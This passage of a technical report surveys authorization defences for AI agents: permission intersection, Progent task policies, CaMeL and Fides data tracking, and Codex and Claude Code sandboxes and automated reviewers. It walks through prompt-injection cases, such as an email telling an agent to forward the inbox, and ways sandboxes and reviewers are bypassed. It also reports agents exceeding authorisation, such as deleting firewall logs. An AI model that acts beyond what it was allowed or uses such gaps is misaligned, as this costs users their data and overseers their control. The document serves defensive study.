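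This is close to Red Hat's architecture. One of the agencies' examples shows why the user's permissions must count too. An agent that installs software updates has write access to the whole file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The intersection rule would have prevented this, because the employee didn't have permission to delete them. The guidance doesn't include that rule, but its advice to limit an agent's privileges to its task would also have helped.

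The agencies are also more cautious than either company, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that sorts invoices might qualify, but one that releases payments probably would not under any of the three designs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far asked questions instead of setting requirements. Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, February 2026). Access systems should be able to tell agents from people, and each agent's actions should be traceable both to the agent and to the user who delegated them. The candidate standards include OAuth and its extensions, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Booth, Fisher and colleagues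 also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, and whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The Red Hat and Microsoft designs don't resolve either question.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, now offers a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre still has to write a project description, so companies that want detailed instructions from NIST will have to wait.

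### The case for simple roles

Exact permissions take more work than the designs above tend to suggest, because somebody has to write them, understand them and keep them up to date. With roles, an auditor can find out which employees can release payments through the invoice assistant by reading the manager's role, the assistant's role and the list of managers. When a clerk becomes a manager, an administrator changes one entry.

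The intersection rule preserves much of this simplicity. A company with five user roles and eight agents maintains 13 sets of permissions, and software can calculate the 40 combinations. If the company chose separate permissions for each of 300 employees with each agent, it would have 2,400 sets, and probably nobody would review them all. The joint guidance also recommends roles for agents, provided that each role allows only what the approved tasks require.

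Companies already struggle to apply their access rules to agents. In Baron's survey, only 22% of respondents said they applied these rules "very consistently", and 9% named the identity and access team as mainly responsible for agents' access. A detailed policy that nobody is clearly responsible for may protect less than a coarse one that an administrator checks every quarter. Where one role would become too broad, a company can use Red Hat's method and deploy the same agent several times with different permissions, which keeps each role short enough to read.

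But roles stay simple by leaving out the details of the task. The clerk and the assistant are both allowed to draft payments, so the intersection of their permissions allows a draft for any supplier and any amount, even when the clerk has asked only about invoice 4417.

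## Limits set for each task and checked at every tool call: Progent

Any role that covers more than one task leaves a surplus like the clerk's permission to draft payments to every supplier. If N(t) is the set of tool calls that task t requires, a role R for the tasks t₁ to tₙ must satisfy

N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ) ⊆ R.

While the agent works on one of these tasks, it can also make every call that only the other tasks require. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes this as typical of companies, where agents have access to every tool their role might need, whatever their current task.

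*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of a fixed policy with two requests to an email assistant. If the user wants to send Alice an update, the assistant needs `send_email`. If the user wants a summary of unread emails, it doesn't, and an instruction hidden in one of them could get the assistant to send private messages to a stranger. A policy that always allows `send_email`, because the first request needs it, also allows this attack. Fixed spending limits have the same weakness. A limit of $500 per transaction doesn't stop an agent told to pay $100 from paying $499, even though, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, the limit doesn't authorize the larger payment.

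Progent is a research system that creates a separate policy for each task and checks every tool call against it. Shi and colleagues first posted the Progent paper in April 2025 and have since revised it. Developers can build Progent into the agent's program as a library, or users can route the agent's traffic through a Progent proxy. In both cases, ordinary software outside the model enforces the policy.

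### What a policy looks like

A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list or match a text pattern. In simplified notation, a policy for the clerk's request about invoice 4417 could be:

```
allow   read_invoice     when number = 4417
allow   draft_payment    when invoice = 4417 and amount <= 1200
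forbid  release_payment
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid calls before those that allow them. If no rule matches, it refuses the call. The third rule above is therefore unnecessary at first, but it would still block releases if somebody later added a rule that allowed them.

When Progent refuses a tool call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. By default, it explains the refusal in an error message and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

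*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but by default do not check whether each call is authorised.

A company can also write general rules that apply to every task, which Progent checks before the task's own policy. A task policy cannot override a general prohibition, so a company can use these prohibitions to enforce the limits of its existing roles. If a general rule allows a tool call, Progent permits it even if the task policy would have refused it. Companies therefore need to be more careful with general permissions than with general prohibitions.

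### The example from P1 to P5

Nobody could write rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write them. The model receives the list of tools and the user's request and proposes the first policy. After each tool call, it decides whether the policy may need to change. It does this without seeing the call's result, so text in the result cannot influence the decision. The model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that a change may be needed.

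In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The tools this requires are not clear until the agent has read the email.

| Step | Policy | What it allows | The agent's call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | Searching for Alice's email | `search_emails` | The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack |
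| 2 | P2 | Also reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | `get_slack_info` | The user's Slack name is `alice` |
| 3 | P3 | As P2, but Slack messages only to `alice` | `read_emails`, for the latest 20 | One email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address |
| 4 | P4, same as P3 | No change | `send_email` to the outside address | Progent refuses, because no rule allows `send_email` |
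| 5 | P5, same as P4 | No change | `send_slack_msg` to `alice` | Progent allows the call, and the agent completes the task |

The change from P1 to P2 needs approval before it takes effect because it adds permissions, while Progent applies the change from P2 to P3 automatically because it only removes them. After step 3, the model that writes the policy may detect the injected instruction and leave the policy unchanged. If it follows the instruction instead, it proposes to allow `send_email`, and the attack succeeds only if the approver agrees.

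Alice's list and the injected instruction both reached the agent as text in an email, and both led it to try new tools, but the user had asked the agent to follow Alice's list. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within an existing permission, such as the user's Slack name, from a request to extend the permission. They suggest that a company could authorise some extensions in advance, for example by letting an agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. Users can similarly set Progent to approve expansions for particular tools automatically and ask about the rest.

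### How a solver compares two policies

Progent uses an SMT solver to decide whether a proposed change needs approval. This is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise it is an expansion. To test this, Progent builds a formula Φ for each tool in each policy. Φ(v) is true if no forbidding rule applies to the arguments v and at least one allowing rule does. P′ is a narrowing if, for every tool and all possible arguments v,

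Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v).

The solver looks for a counterexample. If the old policy allows drafts of up to 1,200 euros and the new one up to 1,000, none exists. If the new limit is 1,500 euros, a draft of 1,300 is a counterexample, and the change needs approval.

Some changes add and remove permissions at once, such as a change from "messages to Alice" to "messages to Bob". Under the formal definition by Shi and colleagues, this is an expansion because it allows at least one new call. Their informal description of an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls would not cover this case. Because the formal definition applies to the whole change, the removal has to wait for approval together with the addition. If the approver rejects the change, the old policy remains in force, including the permission to write to Alice that is no longer necessary for the task. A human reviewer could avoid this by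 editing the proposal instead of rejecting it.

These rules produce a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Between two approved expansions, the sets of allowed calls satisfy

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

An injected instruction by itself therefore cannot give the agent a new permission, even if it completely deceives the model that writes the policies.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the first policy was narrow enough, whether the allowed calls are harmless, or whether a narrowing keeps the right permissions. Suppose P2 allows Slack messages to anyone and a forged directory entry gives the attacker's name as the user's. The model might then narrow the rule to the attacker's name, and the solver would accept this as a subset of P2. This would allow no new calls, but Progent would now block messages to the real user. Injected text could also cause the model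 to remove a permission the task needs, and restoring it would require approval.

If the approver accepts every request, all expansions count as approved and the guarantee restricts nothing. Shi and colleagues used this setting for their main tests.

### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

AgentDojo is a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software. An agent works on a user's task while some of the tool results contain an attacker's instructions, and the benchmark measures separately whether the agent completes the user's task and the attacker's. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out 39.9% of the attacks without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that on both benchmarks the agents completed about as many of the users'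 tasks with Progent as without it.

They also compared four ways of handling changes to the policy on AgentDojo.

| Setting | What happens to proposed changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | The first policy stays in force throughout | 2.5% |
| Deny all | Progent applies narrowings and rejects expansions | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all | Progent applies every change | 1.0% |
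| Human review | A person checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy provided most of the protection, reducing attack success from 39.9% to 2.5% on its own. Many requests in the benchmark state the goal clearly enough for a model to work out the necessary tools in advance. Approving all changes was safer than keeping the first policy and let the agent complete more tasks, because later policies could use what the agent had learned. Denying all expansions was the safest automatic setting, but in the example with Alice's email it would stop the agent from reading the other emails or posting to Slack.

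For the 0% result with human review, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow money transfers to arbitrary recipients and would reject every malicious address. Real reviewers make mistakes, so their results would probably fall between 0% and the result for the setting that approves everything.

Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. This suggests that Progent would interrupt users much less than a system that asks about every call. It doesn't show how often users would be interrupted, because the percentage is of updates rather than tasks, and an update that leaves the permissions unchanged counts as a narrowing. Even the short example with Alice's email requires one approval.

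On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues reduced attack success to 0% with handwritten rules. A company that knows its tools could also write rules by hand for frequent tasks and let the model write policies for the others.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and nine other defences against attacks that adapt to the defence instead of using a fixed text. On GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with Progent and 52.4% without any defence. Progent also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. The 7.7% is a more realistic estimate of Progent's protection than the 1.0% in the original Progent paper, since attackers can change their text. However, the two figures are not directly comparable because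 the models differ.

The benefit also depends on how well the model resists attacks by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 carried out only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack almost never worked against the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, so a low attack success rate on that test is weak evidence that the defence works.

### Where a task policy can fail

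Progent's first policy is only as precise as the user's request and the model's reading of it. If the clerk writes "sort out the supplier payments", the model may reasonably allow drafts to every supplier. The solver cannot detect that this is too broad, because there is no earlier policy to compare it with. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that limits derived from tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can request more than the user intended.

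Vague requests are also the most dangerous without a defence. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the request left the action to outside content, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list". When the request named the action, the rate was 63.9% if details such as the payee were left open and 43.3% if they were not. With Progent, the rate was at most 11% in every group, partly because its policies for vague requests often allowed only tools that read data. The agent then needs an approved expansion of the policy before it can do most of the tasks on the list.

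An attacker can also do harm through arguments that the policy allows. The amount and payee for invoice 4417 come from the invoice. If the invoice contains a false bank account, the model may copy that account into the policy, and Progent will approve the payment to the fraudster. Progent also checks calls one at a time, so a rule that allows a payment of 1,200 euros would also allow a second identical payment unless an update removes the permission after the first.

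Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They removed two such AgentDojo attacks, which steered the agent towards a different hotel, because even a person could not have recognised the manipulation. Removing them is fair in a test of permissions, but a company that receives false invoices needs another safeguard, such as comparing the bank account with its supplier records.

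Tools with hidden effects can also get past Progent. For example, a tool that opens web pages seems only to read, but an agent can put confidential text into the web address, which sends it to the site's owner. A rule that allows all reading tools would let this through. Zhou and Zhang's proposed "effect contracts" would help. These would be compiled from program analysis, records of earlier calls and developers' descriptions, and tools whose code is unavailable would be run in a sandbox. Comparing versions could then reveal new effects. The proxy also misses tools built into the agent that bypass MCP, and no check on tool calls covers everything that an agent's own code does once it runs.

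Finally, approvers make mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested attacks that told the policy-writing model to allow more tools, with every change approved automatically. Attack success increased only slightly, so the model evidently resisted most of these instructions, but the solver contributed nothing to that result. A person asked to allow `send_email` has to judge whether the task needs it. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing approvers what the additional access would make possible and whether a less intrusive way exists. They also suggest that one approval should cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, so that approvers have fewer requests to read.

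### Tracking data with CaMeL and Fides

Two permitted calls can disclose data together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the clerk wants a summary of the morning's supplier emails posted to a Slack channel. The policy has to allow the agent to read the emails and to post any text in that channel, since nobody knows the summary in advance. If one email contains a confidential price and a competing supplier can read the channel, the agent can disclose the price without breaking a rule. To prevent this, a system has to track where the text came from.

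Untrusted data can also affect what the agent sends. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an email summarising news from the web. Whoever wrote one of the pages can influence the email, perhaps by inserting a harmful link, even though the user asked for every step.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data processing. A planning model writes a program from the user's request before it receives any tool results. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks the security policies before each tool call. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts details such as a price from an email. Text in the email cannot change the program because the planning model never receives the email.

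The planning model therefore needs the format of every tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the tool descriptions in its two benchmarks lacked this information. Adding it was necessary for reasonable performance, though the paper describes this as modest work that developers have to do only once per set of tools.

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's normal setting let through 23.1% of attacks that used false data rather than false instructions, and that only its strictest setting stopped them all.

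Fides, a system from Microsoft, attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for confidentiality, which lists who may read the data, and one for integrity, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted. If a summary combines two emails with the permitted readers S₁ and S₂, its permitted readers are

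S = S₁ ∩ S₂.

The agent may send the summary to a group only if everyone in it may read both emails. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email and Ben, Carla and Dan may read the other, only Ben and Carla may receive the summary. Fides would block a message to a channel that also includes Ana, even if the agent has permission to post there.

The integrity label protects the decision to act. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can have a second model, which has no tools, summarise the emails, and then send the summary without reading the emails or the summary. Injected instructions can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but they cannot make the planning model send it to somebody else.

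Some tasks require the planning model to get information from the data before it can continue. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the latest emails, the next step depends on whether the emails contain a request. Fides can limit the second model's answer to yes or no. That is enough for the planning model to continue but leaves almost no room for injected instructions, so a policy can allow the next step.

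Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected errors in the benchmark's scoring, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against Fides with policy checks. They had marked every data field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. A company doesn't have such a list and could miss a field that an attacker later uses. The protection also reduces the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

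| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four environments, the agent completed 84% of tasks without protection and 50% with Fides. Better models reduce this loss. In the travel tasks, Fides completed 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Part of the loss is intentional. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and Fides blocks the resulting payments because the file is untrusted.

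Alice's list creates the same problem. Progent can complete that task because an approver can extend the policy, whereas Fides blocks important actions based on untrusted text unless its policy makes an exception. This makes Progent more flexible, and it needs no labels, but it cannot keep the supplier's price out of the Slack channel.

Fides also tracks only direct flows of data, so an observer who can see which tools an agent calls may still infer something about what it read, such as whether an email contained a meeting request. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would essentially mean blocking every public action after the agent had read anything confidential.

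### Choosing a plan that needs fewer permissions

Progent and Fides limit how an agent carries out a plan but don't limit which plan it chooses. If the invoice assistant plans to export the whole supplier table to confirm one supplier's bank details, a policy fitted exactly to that plan still allows it far more data than the task requires.

MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) developed, fits permissions to a proposed plan. It uses the hierarchy of OAuth scopes, in which a broad scope includes narrower ones, and selects a set that covers the plan at the lowest cost. In its basic form, such a problem gives each scope s a cost c(s) that reflects how much access it grants, and minimises

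Σ c(s)·x(s), with x(s) = 1 if the system grants scope s and 0 otherwise,

on the condition that the granted scopes cover every tool call in the plan. MiniScope would find suitable permissions for exporting the supplier table, but it would not suggest opening a single record instead.

The set of scopes MiniScope selects may not be the only reasonable one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique. For example, one set of scopes might let an agent read all supplier records, and another might let it change a single record. Neither set contains the other, so the choice depends on whether the company worries more about disclosure or about false entries.

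An agent should therefore look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions, as Zhou and Zhang propose, before a system such as MiniScope selects new permissions. If the agent has to look at some data before it can tell which plans would work, the user could first allow a limited search and decide about further access once the agent has proposed a plan.

Agents don't do this reliably by themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that 6 of the 11 agents tested on *ToolPrivBench* chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, and proposes making privilege a factor in the agent's planning. Progent encourages something similar after it blocks a call, since its refusal message tells the agent to look for another way. If Progent blocks the export of the supplier table, the assistant may find that it can open the one record it needs.

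## Sandboxes and approval prompts in coding agents

A check on tool calls works best when each tool does one kind of thing, as `draft_payment` does, but a coding agent's most useful tool is a shell, which runs any command the agent writes. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents that can run on a developer's computer, therefore combine checks on commands with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a process can reach.

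### Why checking the command is not enough

A developer might allow the agent to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The check on the tool call receives only those two words, but npm then runs whatever program the project's `package.json` file names, and that program may start others. The agent can edit both `package.json` and the tests, so it largely determines what `npm test` does. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` permits even more, because a Python program can delete files, contact servers and start other programs without another tool call.

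To judge a command before it runs, a check would have to analyse every program the command might start, including any it downloads. The operating system can instead enforce limits when any of these programs tries to open a file or a network connection. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, these limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

The application's own checks remain necessary because the sandbox covers only part of the agent. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands but not hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points), MCP servers or the built-in tools for reading and editing files. Anthropic explains that developers who want one boundary around everything have to run the whole program in a container or similar wrapper. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the same division in Codex, where MCP servers, app connectors and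 browser use have separate controls.

The read restrictions in Claude Code's sandbox don't apply to the built-in Read tool, according to a University of Vermont guide, so a developer can block a file in the sandbox and still leave it open to that tool. A permission rule against reading the file covers both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's settings.

### File and network limits

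OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the default sandbox in Codex, where commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders and cannot use the network. Claude Code's sandbox has similar limits, but developers have to switch it on.

| System | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter |
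| Windows | Its own sandbox, in a stronger and a weaker version | None, except through WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows |

On macOS, Codex and Claude Code run each command under a Seatbelt policy, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the command's operations against it. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the file system, in which protected folders are read-only or missing, and seccomp blocks certain requests to the kernel. On Windows, Codex has two versions of its sandbox. The stronger one runs commands under separate low-privilege accounts and restricts them with file permissions and firewall rules. The weaker one isolates the network less well and cannot enforce every combination of read and write rules, and Codex refuses any policy that it cannot enforce.

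Both products use a proxy outside the sandbox that forwards connections only to permitted domains. Claude Code asks the developer for approval the first time a command needs a new domain. Its proxy checks the name of the requested host but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so if a developer allows `github.com`, the proxy can't distinguish the company's private repository from a stranger's public one. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could send data out through an allowed domain like this.

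Reading is less restricted than writing. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including the files that hold cloud credentials and SSH keys. They also inherit the session's environment variables, which often contain credentials. Developers can change both defaults.

A limit on writing also protects less if somebody later runs the written files outside the sandbox. An agent confined to the project folder can change a build script there, and the developer may then run that script in a terminal with full permissions. Codex prevents one form of this by keeping the project's `.git` folder read-only, because Git runs scripts stored there. It cannot make ordinary scripts read-only, since editing them is often the task.

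When the sandbox doesn't work, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, whereas Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the policy. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), Codex on Linux and Windows used to allow access to a path when it could not determine whether the policy permitted it, but has blocked such access since version 0.150.0.

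### Permission profiles in Codex

A permission profile in Codex is a named set of file and network rules. OpenAI supplies `:read-only`, `:workspace`, which allows writing to the project and temporary folders, and `:danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox. Developers and administrators can define their own, usually by extending one of the first two:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-tests"

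[permissions.project-tests]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-tests.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.project-tests.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.project-tests.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

This profile keeps the limits of `:workspace` but blocks the `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. It allows connections to a single domain, the registry from which npm downloads packages. Switching the network on without a domain rule gives commands unrestricted network access. Where file rules overlap, the more specific path takes precedence, so the ban on `.env` applies even though the rest of the folder is writable.

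A profile works like a role for the agent. Somebody selects it by name in the application, Codex translates it into settings for Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and the operating system enforces it. Unlike Progent's policies, a profile doesn't adapt to each request, so an agent that only has to answer a question about the code can still edit the code unless the developer switches to `:read-only`.

In July 2026, OpenAI still labelled profiles a beta feature that might change. Profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the old `sandbox_mode` setting, even by mistake, Codex normally uses the old settings and ignores the profile. Codex also combines profile definitions that share a name, so the name alone doesn't determine what a profile permits. If a company's configuration file defines a profile called `server` with one project folder,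 and a developer adds a second folder under the same name in a personal file, Codex applies both.

### Settings that developers cannot change

A company that wants limits its users cannot override has to set them as requirements. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements from managed defaults, which users can change during a session and which Codex restores the next time it starts. An administrator can use requirements to rule out full access or to list the permitted profiles. If the administrator lists profiles, Codex rejects all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

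Requirements can differ between groups of users. For example, a company could limit contractors to `:read-only` and let employees edit code. The user's role determines which profiles are available, and the operating system enforces the one selected. If a user belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching rule, so the order of the rules can determine whether a contractor who is also listed as a developer can edit code.

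Codex downloads these group rules from OpenAI's service, but starts without them if the download fails and it has no valid stored copy. A company can set minimum rules that don't depend on the download by installing a requirements file on the computer itself. On Windows in June 2026, an administrator's ban on reading certain files applied to Codex's own file tools but not to programs started from the shell.

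In Claude Code, an administrator can require the sandbox, stop the program from starting without it and forbid retries outside it. Developers cannot change these on-off settings, but they can add entries to settings that are lists, because Claude Code combines lists from all configuration files. The administrator can prevent this for the lists of allowed domains and re-opened folders, but not for `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Permission rules are stricter, since users cannot undo a ban set by an administrator, according to the University of Vermont.

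### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a date library to a JavaScript project and run the tests. A check on tool calls would receive little more than some file edits, `npm install` with the library's name, and `npm test`. The following table shows what the sandbox does at each step with the supplied `:workspace` profile and then with `project-tests`.

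| Step | `:workspace` | `project-tests` |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits code in the project folder | Codex allows it | Codex allows it |
| npm downloads the library | The operating system blocks the connection, and Codex asks for approval to run the command outside the sandbox | The proxy allows the connection |
| The library's install script runs | If somebody approved the previous step, the script runs without the sandbox | The script runs in the sandbox |
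| `npm test` starts the test programs | They run in the sandbox | They run in the sandbox |
| A test reads `.env` | The operating system allows it | The operating system blocks it |
| A test contacts an outside server | The operating system blocks it | The proxy blocks it |
| A faulty test deletes the developer's documents | The operating system blocks it | The operating system blocks it |
| A faulty test deletes the project's source code | The operating system allows it | The operating system allows it |

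Many npm packages run scripts during installation. With `:workspace`, a developer asked to approve the installation of a date library probably thinks of the download, but approval also lets the library's script read SSH keys and send them anywhere. With `project-tests`, the script can still read the keys, because `:workspace` permits reading outside the project, but it can connect only to the registry. The developer could tighten the profile by blocking access to everything on the disk except the project and the system files that common tools need.

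The stricter profile takes some effort to set up because npm normally keeps downloaded packages in the developer's home directory, and the installation may fail until the developer permits writing to that folder. Neither profile protects the source code from a faulty test, since the agent needs to be able to change the code. The developer has to rely on version control for that protection.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase with network access, then runs the agent offline by default. It also removes the secrets configured for setup before the agent starts. This suits projects whose packages are known in advance, because an offline agent cannot download another library if it finds it needs one partway through.

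### How often developers approve

The sandbox reduces prompts because the agent can work inside it without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have required a developer's approval. That is 92.8% fewer prompts than asking about every action, but the true reduction is smaller because an agent without a sandbox could still read files without asking. The ratio also depends on the work and the settings.

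Developers approve nearly all the prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Like OpenAI's count, these figures are self-reported. They don't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

A study commissioned by Anthropic gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after many harmless ones. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The dangerous commands never ran, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so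 developers working on their own projects may be more careful. There seems to be no published independent study of how developers respond to these prompts.

Codex used to have a policy called `untrusted`, under which it asked for approval before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that OpenAI removed the policy in August 2026. To review particular changes, developers can still write a rule that triggers a prompt for a command such as `git push`.

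### How often automated reviewers err

Both companies now offer a second model that answers the prompts for the developer. In Codex, Auto-review reviews only requests to leave the sandbox or to use tools with side effects outside it. In Claude Code's auto mode, ordinary permission rules allow most actions, such as file reads and edits within the project, and the second model reviews the rest, including most shell commands. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. New Claude Code users on these plans therefore have an automated reviewer but no sandbox unless they switch one on, while Codex users start with a sandbox and answer the prompts themselves.

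Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and text injected into a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A fast first stage is deliberately set to block too readily, and a slower second stage checks the actions the first would block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

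Two error rates describe such a reviewer:

false-positive rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions

false-negative rate = dangerous actions allowed / all dangerous actions

Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 tool calls by its employees. The rate at which it allows actions it should block varies widely between tests.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share allowed |
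|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The 1,053 commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| The human testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
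| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

The 17% deserves the most attention because it comes from actions that agents really attempted, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the errors that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Trębacz and colleagues obtained the 0.7% from attacks that ran foreign code, stole secrets or uploaded data. When they included deletions and tampering, Auto-review missed 9.8%, though they considered many of those cases not very serious.

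In the study with testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both missed 110. This is strong evidence that an automated reviewer is better than an inattentive person at spotting obviously dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about ambiguous ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which the false-negative rate was 81% and many risky changes were made through file edits that bypassed the reviewer.

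Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs attacked both products with prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks switched off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and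 left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

By OpenAI's count, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests and rejected seven. After those seven rejections, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the developer in three, so Trębacz and colleagues report about 200 times fewer interruptions. They don't expect Auto-review to provide firm guarantees, and testers misled it into approving commands. It also doesn't check anything the agent does inside the sandbox, so an automated reviewer at the boundary won't help if the sandbox allows too much.

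### Why developers widen the limits

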